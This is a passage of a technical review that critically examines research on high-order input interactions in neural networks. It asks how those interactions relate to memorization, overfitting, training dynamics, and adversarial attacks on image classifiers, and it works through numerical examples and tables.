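| 1 | 10 | 25% |
| 2 | 90 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 240 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 420 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 504 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 420 | 0.6% |

Random matching could give a much higher figure for order 1. It would give 82% if all ten patches were salient in the comparison model and nine-tenths of first-order effects were positive in both networks. The observed 70% is therefore not very informative unless we know how many single patches were salient and how often their effects were positive.

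At order 6, salient interactions are such a small share of the candidates that chance agreement is negligible under any reasonable assumption. Nearly all of the 32.75% must be real agreement between networks that learned from different images. So chance may account for much of the drop from order 1 to order 6, but a good part of the high-order effect is not memorized.

The difference between positive and negative effects may have a similarly mundane explanation. If about 57% of the comparison model's salient effects were positive and their signs were otherwise random, positive interactions would match about 1.35 times as often as negative ones, the ratio Zhang and colleagues observed.

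Measurement error grows with order, which also makes high-order interactions look less shared between networks than they are. Even if two networks had the same sixth-order interaction, its measured value could pass the salience threshold in one and miss it in the other.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of language models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model further trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. First- and second-order interactions were again the most widely shared. The researchers drew no strong conclusions about interactions of orders 8 to 10 because there were so few of them.

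### Overfitting as noise

The number of possible sets also affects how interaction strength is distributed across orders in overfitted networks. Cheng and colleagues propose that the total strength of generalizable interactions is greatest at order 1 and declines at higher orders, which they call a decay-shaped distribution. They propose that non-generalizable interactions follow a spindle-shaped distribution, which is weak at the lowest and highest orders and strong at the middle ones.

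The spindle comes from a simple model of noise. In a network with random weights, each set's effect is a random draw with the same typical size. The total strength at each order is then proportional to the number of sets of that order. With ten variables, there are 10 sets of order 1, 252 of order 5 and one of order 10. For trained networks, Cheng and colleagues add two adjustable parameters, one for the overall strength and one to account for not all variables interacting.

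This model spreads noise evenly over all nonempty sets of variables. With ten variables, 848 of the 1,023 sets have order 4 or more, so about 83% of the noise is high-order. If overfitting simply adds noise of this kind, an overfitted network will have more high-order effect in total, even if each high-order interaction is no more prone to memorization than a low-order one.

Cheng and colleagues tested the idea by pushing networks toward overfitting in three ways:

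- They kept training image classifiers and a small language model, BERT-Medium, past the point where the gap between training and test loss began to grow.
- They added random noise to the weights of well-trained image classifiers.
- They left the weights alone and added adversarial perturbations to the input images.

The change in the interactions was spindle-shaped in all three cases, and it grew with the amount of noise in the second and third.

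Only the first of these experiments involves overfitting in the usual sense, because adding noise to the weights does not make a network fit its training examples any better. Cheng and colleagues justify the noise by arguing that a feature learned for a few hard examples acts like random noise on all the others. This is plausible, but they assume the new interactions are non-generalizable instead of checking them against test data. A smaller flaw in the first experiment is that it uses the absolute change in strength at each order, so a loss would look the same as a gain.

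Cheng and colleagues also split the interactions of real networks into the two kinds by fitting the strength at each order with a decay curve plus a spindle curve, using four parameters in total. The fit was close, and the spindle part shrank early in training and returned when the loss gap widened. Unlike the other networks, BERT-Medium started with low-order interactions instead of a spindle, probably because it had been pretrained on a large body of text. But this method uses the shape of the overall curve to decide how much of the interaction strength is "generalizable", and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether any particular interaction generalizes.

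The number of sets at each order can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment with wrong labels, Zhou and colleagues averaged over all the sets of a given order instead of adding them up, and high-order interactions still grew stronger as the share of wrong labels rose. Larger measurement errors at high orders might account for some of this, because a network that has fitted wrong labels probably has more irregular outputs.

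### Removing the suspect interactions

If unshared interactions cause overfitting, removing them should narrow the gap between training and test loss. To test this, He and colleagues subtracted the effects of all unshared interactions from each network's score, turned the result back into a probability, and recalculated the loss, without changing the network itself. The gap narrowed considerably, mostly because the training loss rose, while the test loss hardly changed. They conclude that unshared interactions are "the fundamental cause" of overfitting, since these interactions help only on training examples.

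The test is partly circular. It counts an interaction as generalizable if the comparison model also has it, but that model was trained on the test images and their correct labels. On those images, the procedure therefore filters the first network's interactions using information from the correct labels.

For example, suppose the first network has four meaningless interactions on a test image, with effects of +1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to 0. The comparison model has been fitted to this image, so most of its effects favor the correct label, and its signs for the same four sets are +, +, + and −. Keeping only the interactions whose signs match leaves +1, +1 and −1, which raises the score for the correct label by 1 even though the interactions are meaningless. On an image from the first network's training set, which the comparison model has not been fitted to, fewer of the comparison model's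 effects favor the correct label, so the filter raises the score less. The filter also removes whatever the first network had memorized about that image, and both effects narrow the gap.

The result is still what one would expect if the unshared interactions were memorized, but its size is hard to interpret. A fairer version of the experiment would use three sets of images: one for the network, one for the comparison model, and one that neither has seen, for measuring the test loss. It would also help to remove an equally strong random selection of interactions and see whether the gap narrows just as much. Removing the unshared interactions barely changed the test loss, so it did not make the networks better at new images.

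Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, pruned two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 by deleting some of their weights. They removed between 1.2% and 50.2% of the weights of ResNet-56, and between 3.6% and 99.2% of those of VGG-19. They counted an interaction as surviving if it was still salient and had the same sign after pruning.

Light pruning mainly removed interactions of order 4 and above, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply once pruning began removing interactions of orders 1 to 3. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they pruned separate parts of a network. Removing the parts that the network could lose without much harm eliminated only high-order interactions. This test doesn't depend on a comparison model, and it indicates that these classifiers recognize objects mostly with low-order interactions.

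The pruning result is weaker evidence about memorization. About half of the removed high-order effects were positive and half negative, so they largely canceled out, and removing them would barely change the score on the full image whatever their source. If the high-order interactions had stored individual training examples, light pruning should also make the network forget its most unusual examples first. Measuring this would test the link between high-order interactions and memorization more directly.

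### Language models

Memorization is harder to define for language models, which are supposed to retain many facts. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates the information already stored in a model from the information it takes from the prompt. In one example prompt, the premise is that Peter is a pianist and Emily is his apprentice, and the question is "Emily plays the".

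They divide the effect of each set of question words into three parts:

1. The memorized effect is the interaction's effect when the model gets only the question.
2. The in-context effect is the change when the premise is added, averaged over ten versions of the prompt that are logically equivalent but have different names, wording or irrelevant details.
3. The "chaotic" effect is the difference between the original prompt and that average, so it reflects wording that shouldn't matter.

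Suppose a pair of words has an effect of 1.0 with the question alone, 0.4 on average with the premise, and 0.5 in the original prompt. The memorized effect is 1.0, the in-context effect is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the chaotic effect is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. These sum to 0.5, the effect in the original prompt.

Lou and colleagues report the in-context and chaotic shares for three models, and the memorized share is the remainder.

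| Model | Memorized | In-context | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5% | 39.1% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | 49.6% | 42.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.0% | 45.2% | 7.8% |

Memorized effects occurred at all orders, but the premise mainly canceled high-order ones, while it strengthened or reversed a small number of low-order ones. Lou and colleagues interpret this as the model using the premise to filter out irrelevant associations.

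Part of the cancellation may come from averaging. The effects with the premise are averages over ten prompts, while those without it come from a single prompt. A high-order effect that changes with the wording shrinks in the average, so it appears to be canceled by the premise. The small chaotic share suggests that this problem is limited overall, but it could be larger at high orders. The study also used only ten handmade prompts and models that are now old.

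"Memorized" here means anything the model supplies without the premise, including common facts such as that the sun rises in the east. This is much broader than fitting training examples by details that don't generalize. The most clearly faulty memory in the paper, the interaction between "Emily" and "plays", is also low-order. It strongly favored "piano", and 76% of that effect was present without the premise. When Lou and colleagues replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", a famous violinist, the model answered "violin" despite the premise.

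Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller, more specialized data set, is a closer parallel to overfitting in image classifiers. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the interactions of several models with 3 to 8 billion parameters as the models learned to label emotions, answer legal questions or follow instructions. Early on, often within the first 1,000 steps, fine-tuning mostly removed high-order interactions whose effects canceled out. Later it added new high-order interactions that also canceled out, and their growth was strongly correlated with the widening gap between training and test loss. The interactions that lasted throughout fine-tuning were mostly low-order.

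Zhang, Cheng and colleagues counted an interaction as generalizable if a language model with a different architecture had it too. This avoids the circularity of using a model fitted to the test data, but two language models may have memorized the same famous passage because their training texts overlap. An interaction used to recall that passage would then appear in both models and count as generalizable.

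Verbatim memorization, or word-for-word recall of training text, would be a cleaner case because the usual tests compare a model's output with the original text and don't involve interactions. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) counts a sequence as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), reproduces the next 32 exactly. It applies this test to the Pythia models, whose training data are public. Some of the sequences that pass are standard blocks of computer code, which casts doubt on the definition. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that measures of memorization disagree even about the same strings during the same training run.

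Some results on verbatim recall bear on interaction order, but they support different conclusions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that simple and predictable text is easier to memorize, which suggests that a short phrase may often be enough to trigger recall. The survey also describes a hypothesis that memorized content is more sensitive to changes in the input than general knowledge is, which would be expected if recall depended on many words at once. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, cites earlier work in which the first tokens of the context triggered the strongest recall. This could come from a few early tokens acting separately or from an interaction among many of them.

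Comparing the interactions in a memorized passage with those in an unfamiliar passage of similar difficulty would help settle this question. But to keep the calculation manageable, researchers would have to group a prompt's 32 tokens into about ten phrases, which could hide the high-order interactions they were looking for.

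## Do networks learn low-order interactions first?

In the networks researchers have tracked through training, low-order interactions grow strong before high-order ones. But a network with random weights already has many salient interactions, mostly of middle order, and training first removes them. High-order interactions therefore fall before they rise. They begin to rise at about the time the generalization gap opens, which Quanshi Zhang's group interprets as the start of overfitting.

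### Two phases

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) first reported this pattern in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*. They trained seven networks on six datasets (four of images, one of movie-review sentences and one of three-dimensional shapes). At several points during training, they extracted the salient AND and OR interactions among ten randomly chosen patches, words or clusters of points, and added up their strength at each order.

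Before training, most of the interaction strength was at the middle orders. In the first phase, middle- and high-order interactions shrank until almost only the lowest-order ones remained. In the second phase, the networks added interactions of gradually increasing order, and some ended up with many middle- and high-order interactions.

Ren and colleagues set out to explain the two phases and found them again in similar networks. They divided the interaction strength at each order by the average over all orders, so their charts show only relative strength. An order can appear to grow in these charts just because the others shrink.

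The link to overfitting is partly a matter of definition, because Zhang and colleagues set the boundary between the phases at the epoch (one pass through the training data) when the gap between test and training loss began to widen. Their empirical finding is that most networks had almost only low-order interactions just before that epoch. The timing does coincide, but this doesn't show that the later interactions are harmful. A gap opens in most long training runs, and test accuracy was still rising in the second phase. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that networks learn both useful and overfitted interactions during this phase.

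Ren and colleagues also randomly reset 1% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5% in the bird photographs, to make overfitting easier to see. Memorizing these labels probably caused some of the late rise in high-order interactions in those networks. But the two phases also appeared with Tiny-ImageNet, the movie reviews and the shapes, where they changed no labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared images within the same network. They mislabeled 0.17% of the training images, which is about 100 of the 60,000 in MNIST. The networks used interactions of much higher order on 100 mislabeled images than on 100 ordinary ones. This is better evidence that memorizing an image takes high-order interactions than the earlier comparison by Zhou and colleagues, whose networks were trained with different shares of wrong labels and could have differed in other ways too. The result still doesn't show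 that the high-order interactions on ordinary images are memorized.

### A theory of shrinking noise

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase with a model in which training gradually removes noise from the network. The argument has three steps:

1. For any masked version of an input, the output is the sum of the effects of the interactions whose variables are all visible. (They treat OR interactions as a kind of AND interaction.)
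2. Training is like a regression that tries to recover the finished network's interactions. The data points are the 2ⁿ masked versions of one input, and the target values are the finished network's outputs on them.
3. Partway through training, noise blurs the signal that an interaction is present. The variance of this noise is 2ᵏσ² for an interaction of order k. The network's interactions at that moment are the ones that minimize the average squared error despite the noise.

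The factor 2ᵏ is the growth of error with order that Chen and colleagues proved. In a regression, this kind of noise acts as a penalty on large effects. If y is the target output and w the effect assigned to a set, the quantity to minimize is

$$\underset{T}{\text{average}}\Big(y_T-\sum_{S\subseteq T} w_S\Big)^2+\sigma^2\sum_{S}2^{|S|}\,w_S^2$$

The penalty doubles with each additional variable. High orders are also at a disadvantage because an AND of k variables is present in only one out of 2ᵏ masked versions, so leaving it out adds little error. If the finished network had a single interaction, with effect w\*, and the regression could use only that one, the solution would be w\*/(1 + 4ᵏσ²). The table shows the share of the final effect the network would have at different noise levels.

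| Order | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.001 | σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 38% | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 4% | 28% | 80% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 71% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 13% |

When the regression can use all interactions, it can temporarily assign part of a high-order effect to low-order interactions. Suppose the finished network has two variables with a pair effect of 1 and no single effects. At σ² = 0.1, the model assigns 0.21 to each variable alone and 0.23 to the pair. These become 0.16 and 0.64 at σ² = 0.01, and 0.03 and 0.94 at σ² = 0.001. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network that learned mistaken low-order interactions before it learned a high-order one.

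The theory takes the finished network's interactions as given and describes how they develop during training, so it cannot predict whether a network will end up with many high-order interactions. It also cannot predict how many training steps this development takes. Ren and colleagues assume that σ² falls during training, but they acknowledge that they don't know how it depends on the number of steps.

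The noise assumptions are also rough. The model treats the noise in different interactions as independent, but overlapping interactions are computed from some of the same network outputs. For example, the effects of a alone and b alone both subtract the output on the fully masked input, so an error in that output shifts both. The derivation also implies that strong interactions should have relatively less noise than weak ones, yet the model gives all interactions of the same order the same amount. Ren and colleagues checked numerically, for several values of n, that the preference for low orders weakens as σ² falls, but they did not prove it.

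The predicted charts look much like the measured ones in the second phase, but Ren and colleagues chose σ² separately for each stage of training to get the best match and report no measure of the remaining error. The match supports the idea that learning moves from low to high order, but it gives little evidence about the noise. If the variance were the same at every order, the lone interaction above would have an effect of w\*/(1 + 2ᵏσ²), and low orders would still be learned first.

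The first phase, which Ren and colleagues describe as the move from random interactions to the best solution under heavy noise, has no formula of this kind. Zhang and colleagues assume that all interactions start as noise with equal variance, as Cheng and colleagues later did. This conflicts with the doubling rule, under which the variance doubles with each order. With ten variables, equal variances give the same total strength at orders 2 and 8, while the doubling rule gives eight times as much at order 8. The charts of untrained networks could show which assumption is more accurate, but neither paper makes this comparison.

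### Three phases

He and colleagues tracked generalization more directly. They used their comparison model to calculate what share of a network's interaction strength was generalizable at each stage of training, and found three phases in most networks.

Before training, few of the network's interactions matched the comparison model's. The share that matched rose in the first phase, as the network removed its initial interactions and learned low-order ones. In the second phase, the network added interactions of increasing order, which matched less often, and test loss fell more and more slowly. By the third phase, the network had learned almost all of its low-order interactions and added mainly high-order ones that did not match. Training loss continued to fall, while test loss leveled off or rose.

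This splits the earlier second phase into a useful part and a mostly useless one, which fits the observation that test accuracy keeps rising after the gap opens. But He and colleagues don't give a rule for where each phase ends, and they say the cause of the three phases remains unproven.

The falling share is also hard to interpret, because it can fall without any order generalizing worse. At the rates found in the experiment that split Tiny-ImageNet in half, the overall share would drop from about 70% to 51% if a network went from purely first-order interactions to an equal mix of first- and sixth-order ones, even if the rate for each order stayed constant. Chance matches are more common at order 1, so some of the decline could reflect the growing number of variables per interaction.

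### Frequency and order

Research on spectral bias, the tendency to fit low-frequency parts of a function first, is often taken to support the same conclusion. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network on a sum of ten sine waves of one variable. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency waves were larger. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated that, for very wide two-layer networks with inputs on a circle, the time needed to learn a wave grows with the square of its frequency.

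Frequency in this sense is how rapidly the output changes as the input changes. It has nothing to do with how much fine detail a picture contains, and it differs from order, as four functions show:

| | Low order | High order |
|---|---|---|
| **Low frequency** | x₁ | x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ |
| **High frequency** | sin(50x₁) | sin(50(x₁ + x₂ + ⋯ + x₁₀)) |

The function sin(50x₁) goes through almost 16 full waves between −1 and 1, but it has order 1 because it depends on only one variable. The product of ten variables between −1 and 1 changes slowly. With nine of them fixed, it is a straight line in the tenth, with a slope no steeper than 1. If masking sets a variable to a baseline of 0, masking any of the ten makes the product 0, so its only interaction has order 10.

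Masking can't detect frequency because it compares only two values of each variable. With a baseline of 0, sin(50x₁) has a single effect of 0.65 at x₁ = 0.3, and a gently sloping straight line could have the same effect.

Spectral bias, the tendency to learn low frequencies first, doesn't by itself imply that networks learn low-order interactions first. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, trained networks to take the two coordinates of a pixel and return its color. Ordinary networks produced blurry pictures, and supplying sines and cosines of the coordinates restored the detail. A function of two coordinates has no interactions above order 2, so high order cannot explain the difficulty.

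### Binary inputs

Frequency and order are much more closely related when every input is binary. A function can't oscillate along a binary variable, so it can change rapidly only by depending on many variables. A parity does this, since it changes sign whenever one of its variables flips. Its Fourier degree is therefore the counterpart of its frequency.

Under certain conditions, training a very wide network is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, a function that specifies how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Each parity has an eigenvalue under this kernel, and the network learns parities with larger eigenvalues faster. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) proved that the eigenvalue depends only on the parity's degree and never increases when the degree goes up by two.

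The differences in learning time can be large. For the simple kernel exp(x·y/n), which has the same symmetry as a network's kernel but isn't one, each additional degree makes the eigenvalue about ten times smaller when n is 10. A parity of two variables then takes about ten times as long to learn as a single variable, and a parity of three takes about a hundred times as long. But Yang and Salman found that the bias toward low-order interactions almost disappears in deep networks with S-shaped activation functions and large initial weights.

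Learning low-degree parities first also limits the order of a network's interactions. While a network has learned only parities up to degree 3, it cannot have an AND interaction above order 3. This supports the low-to-high path for networks trained on binary data, such as the ten-variable network in Zhou and colleagues' detour experiment. It is less relevant to photographs because, although masked versions of a photograph form a binary grid, the network normally trains on whole photographs, whose pixels have many possible values.

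A random network can be biased toward low degree and still have mostly middle-order interactions. Suppose it has ten input variables and the variance of its parity coefficients shrinks tenfold with each degree. The typical AND effect then shrinks by about 40% with each variable added to the set. But there are 210 sets of four variables and only ten single variables, so the total strength of the effects at each order peaks at order 4.

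Even on binary data, order alone doesn't determine how long learning takes. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, define a function's "leap" as the largest number of new variables that the network must learn at once. With inputs of +1 or −1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new variable. The function x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, although both functions are of order 3.

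They conjecture that with d inputs, training time grows roughly like d² for a leap of 1 or 2 and like d³ for a leap of 3, and they prove a version of this for some cases. With 100 inputs, a leap of 3 would take about 100 times as long. A network may therefore learn a combination of eyes, nose and mouth fairly early if each part is also informative on its own, but take far longer to learn a password check that gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

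The bias toward low degree can also affect which solution a network learns. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) found that several kinds of model, including some transformers, learned solutions close to the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. For example, if x₁ is always +1 in training and the correct output is x₁x₂, that function is x₂, which is wrong whenever x₁ is −1.

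### The interaction bottleneck

Another result from the same research group seems to contradict the two-phase finding. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) measured the joint effects of pairs of variables while varying how many other variables were visible. The average absolute effect was large when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the variables were visible, and small when about half were. They call this U-shaped curve a bottleneck. In 2025, Deng and colleagues also reported it in vision transformers, language models and networks for three-dimensional shapes. The curve was present by the tenth epoch and changed little after that.

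Zhang and colleagues found that networks do not have strong high-order interactions early in training, and that the middle orders are not always the weakest. The result above would contradict both findings if context order were the same as order.

Deng and colleagues explain the U by how strongly each training step affects the joint effects at each context order m. The output is a weighted sum of these joint effects, in which context order m has weight (n − m − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Each joint effect is in turn an average over all contexts of size m, and the number of such contexts is the binomial coefficient C(n − 2, m). If the gradients for different contexts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their average shrinks with the square root of their number. The learning strength is therefore

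$$F^{(m)} \propto \frac{n-m-1}{n(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}$$

With ten variables, the rescaled value is 1 at context order 0, 0.06 at order 5 and 0.11 at order 8. The right end of the U is much lower than the left, at 1/(n − 1) of its height.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the gradients average to zero and are independent across contexts. If a pair of patches helps to identify an object, its gradients should tend to point in similar directions, so averaging would not cancel them. Independence is doubtful too, because two contexts that differ by one patch are nearly the same picture. The 2025 paper tests the zero-mean assumption empirically in its supplement.

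The formula also predicts far too deep a dip when n is the real number of variables. The 2021 study divided images into a 16 × 16 grid, so n is 256, and the formula puts the strength in the middle at about 10⁻³⁸ of its value at context order 0. To get closer to the measured curves, both papers replace n with a smaller number, arguing that a network's internal features are redundant. That may be true, but it means the theory predicts only that there is a dip, not how deep it is.

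### Why the two results don't conflict

Both curves can come from the same outputs. Suppose a function of ten variables gives a random output for every masked version of the input, so there is no network and nothing to learn. The table below shows the expected strengths as a percentage of each column's maximum.

| Order or context order | Total strength of AND interactions of this order | Average absolute joint effect of a pair at this context order |
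|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 35% |
| 2 | 5% | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 85% | 13% |
| 6 | 100% | 19% |
| 7 | 81% | 35% |
| 8 | 43% | 100% |
| 9 | 13% | – |
| 10 | 2% | – |

AND interactions are strongest at the middle orders because there are so many sets of middle size, and the charts add up their strengths. The pairwise measure is weakest at those orders because it averages over many contexts, so positive and negative joint effects cancel.

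Averaging alone can therefore produce the U, even if middle orders are not especially hard to learn. Trained networks are not random functions, and their curves may have other causes as well. Measuring an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the U exists before training. Until that is done, the curve is weak evidence for the 2021 paper's view that networks see differently from people, who get much of their information from half-covered pictures.

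By the conversion formula, a pair can have a strong joint effect at high context order without any high-order interactions. The effect can also come from the many weak interactions that fall below the salience threshold and so are left out of the two-phase charts. With ten variables, 256 sets contain any given pair, and all of them contribute to the pair's joint effect when all the other variables are visible.

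The two kinds of study also differ in how much of the image is visible when they measure interactions. For most of their image networks, Zhang and colleagues and Ren and colleagues divided an early layer into 64 blocks and masked only ten of them, so at least 54 were always visible. Their charts therefore show how interactions change in a nearly complete image, which corresponds to the right end of the U, but not what the network does when half the image is missing.

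## Do adversarial attacks work through high-order interactions?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier mostly changes how patches interact when nearly the whole image is visible. Quanshi Zhang's group concludes from this that attacks work through high-order interactions. The measurements do suggest that combinations of more than two patches are involved. But an attacker tunes the perturbation on the complete image, so its effect should be strongest there whatever the network computes. A network with no interactions can also be easy to attack.

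### Attacks on ImageNet classifiers

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the main experiment. They studied six image classifiers, including ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet photographs, and one network for three-dimensional shapes. Each classifier had two versions, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly.

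Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error, but never moves a pixel more than 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range, from its original value. To compare networks fairly, they adjusted the attack so that the correct category's score fell by about 8 for every image.

They divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, which gives 256 input variables, and used the pairwise measure described earlier. For 200 pairs of patches, they sampled 100 contexts at each context order. They used the log probability of the correct category as the output.

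In the ordinary ResNet-18, the average joint effect at context order 0.95n, with about 243 other patches visible, was 0.01 on normal images and −0.059 on adversarial ones. At context orders below 0.5n, it was only slightly lower on adversarial images than on normal ones. The next table breaks down the total change by context order for the eleven orders measured.

| Other patches visible | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 |
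|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% (five settings) | 5% | 27% |
| 60% to 80% (three settings) | 21% | 31% |
| 85% to 95% (three settings) | 74% | 42% |

Ren and colleagues found the same result when they masked patches with zeros instead of average values. Joint effects that favored the wrong category rose, again mainly at high context orders. Stronger attacks caused larger changes, but not only at the highest orders. When the number of attack steps increased from 4 to 32, the change grew 2.7-fold at context order 0.95n and 2.9-fold at 0.7n.

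These shares exaggerate how much the highest context orders contribute to the error. A joint effect has less weight in the output as context order rises, so a change at 0.95n counts for less than a tenth as much as an equal change at 0.5n. If all the changes go in the same direction, then after weighting, contexts with more than 80% of the patches visible account for about 29% of the fall in the ordinary network's output over the measured range, and those with 50% to 80% visible account for about 48%. Under the same assumption, contexts with less than half the patches visible account for about half of the fall in the adversarially trained network's output.

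### What adversarial training changed

To explain this difference, Ren and colleagues measured how consistently a pair of patches acts across contexts. Their disentanglement measure is

$$D^{(m)} = \underset{\text{images, pairs}}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\big|\,\text{average}_S\,\Delta(i,j,S)\,\big|}{\text{average}_S\,\big|\Delta(i,j,S)\big|}$$

where Δ(i, j, S) is the joint effect of patches i and j in one context S of size m. If a pair's effects in four contexts are +3, +1, +2 and +2, its ratio is 1. If they are +3, −1, +2 and −2, they partly cancel and the ratio is 0.25.

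Adversarially trained networks had higher values than ordinary ones, especially at low context orders. Ren and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained networks' simple local features are more specific to a category. In their example, an attacker who wants a picture of a duck classified as a bicycle would have to build the bicycle's large-scale features out of local features that clearly belong to a duck. This is difficult, so the attacker has to change the local features.

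The measure doesn't quite test this explanation, because it shows whether a pair consistently raises or lowers one category's score, but not whether the same pair also affects other categories. A simpler explanation is that an adversarially trained network needs a larger perturbation before its score falls by 8, and a larger perturbation is more likely to change what single patches look like.

Ren and colleagues also reversed the attack, starting from adversarial examples and pushing the network toward the correct answer. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the attack moved images an average distance of 18.69 from the originals, and the reverse attack reduced that distance to 11.45. For the ordinary version, the reverse attack increased the distance from 9.72 to 13.57. They attribute the adversarially trained network's better recovery to low-order interactions. But its recovery would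 also be better if its error changed more smoothly between nearby images, because the reverse attack would then roughly retrace the first. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, so training networks to rely more on interactions of particular orders is a more direct test.

### A perturbation tuned to the full image

The averages in this experiment contain less information about particular combinations than the word "interaction" suggests. Let V(t) be the average output when t randomly chosen patches are visible. With random pairs and random contexts, the average joint effect at context order m is exactly

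$$V(m+2) - 2V(m+1) + V(m)$$

This is the curvature of the graph of average output against the number of visible patches. A value of −0.059 near the full image means that the correct category's score falls faster and faster as the last patches of an adversarial image appear. It doesn't show which patches are responsible.

The published values are too large to equal this average. Over all context orders, they would add up to a fall of about 125 in the log-probability, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that lowered the category's score by 8. The 200 pairs probably interacted more strongly than most. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to the numbers, but it shows what can produce the pattern.

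The attacker optimizes the perturbation only on the complete image, so it need not work when patches are missing. Masking a patch removes part of the perturbation and adds a grey square that wasn't there during the optimization. If the attack quickly loses its effect under masking, the curve has to bend most sharply near the full image. That bend would result from how the attacker chose the perturbation, and wouldn't show that the network's high-order interactions were fragile to begin with.

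How quickly this loss grows with context order m still gives some evidence about the order of the interactions affected. By the conversion formula, a change in second-order interactions would appear equally at every context order, while the effect of a change at order k would grow roughly in proportion to (m/n)ᵏ⁻². In the ordinary ResNet-18, the change was about 18 times as large at 0.95n as at 0.5n, which is between the factors of about 13 expected for order 6 and 25 for order 7. In the adversarially trained version, the factor was 1.7, close to the 1.9 expected for order 3.

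These are only rough equivalents, because real networks have a mixture of orders. They suggest that attacks on ordinary networks involve larger combinations of patches than attacks on adversarially trained ones. But the suggested combinations contain perhaps half a dozen patches out of 256, whereas Ren and colleagues describe "large-scale collaborations among most pixels in the image".

Two controls would help separate the network's properties from the attacker's. One would optimize the perturbation on images with half the patches masked and check whether the largest changes move to the middle context orders. The other would lower the score by the same amount with ordinary blur or fog. If blur or fog produced the same pattern, the pattern would have little to do with attacks.

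### The argument from noise

The group also argues mathematically that high-order interactions are more sensitive to noise. In the simplest version, Chen and colleagues proved that if each masked output has independent noise of variance s, the variance of an interaction doubles with each increase in order, from 4s at order 2 to 256s at order 8.

An attack doesn't shift the masked outputs independently, however, and the pattern of the shifts determines which interactions change. With ten patches, three possible patterns are:

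| What the attack does to the masked outputs | How the AND interactions change |
|---|---|
| Lowers each output by 0.8 per visible patch | Each single patch loses 0.8; higher orders stay the same |
| Shifts each output at random, typically by 0.5 | Typically by 1 at order 2 and by 8 at order 8 |
| Lowers only the output on the full image, by 8 | The order-10 interaction loses 8; lower orders stay the same |

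The first and third attacks do equal damage on the full image, one entirely through order-1 interactions and the other entirely through order-10 interactions. The random shifts change some interactions by as much as the third attack does, but these changes almost cancel, so the output on the full image moves by only about 0.5. A very sensitive interaction may therefore be of no use to an attacker.

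The published theorems use a different model, in which the noise enters through the input. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2023) proved the main result, and *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) applied it to ordinary networks. Both papers write an interaction as a Taylor series and start with its simplest term, the product of the k variables in the set. They choose the baseline values so that every variable is the same distance τ from its masked state.

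If noise with variance σ² is added independently to each variable, the product gets multiplied by k factors of the form 1 + noise/τ. Each factor has an average of 1 and an average square of 1 + σ²/τ². Since the factors are independent, their average squares multiply, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

$$\text{Var} = U^2\left[\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{k}-1\right]$$

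where U is the interaction's effect without noise. Both papers emphasize that this grows exponentially with order. But when the noise is small compared with τ, the growth is close to linear for the orders researchers usually measure. The table below also shows a worst case, in which every variable moves toward its baseline by a tenth of the distance.

| Order | Typical change from random noise (σ = 0.1τ) | Loss in the worst case |
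|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 19% |
| 8 | 29% | 57% |

The 2023 paper on Bayesian networks proves that, for more complicated Taylor terms, the variance rises when a term gains another variable. It extends this result from single terms to whole interactions informally, by assuming that the coefficients are "usually chaotic" and so don't favor any order.

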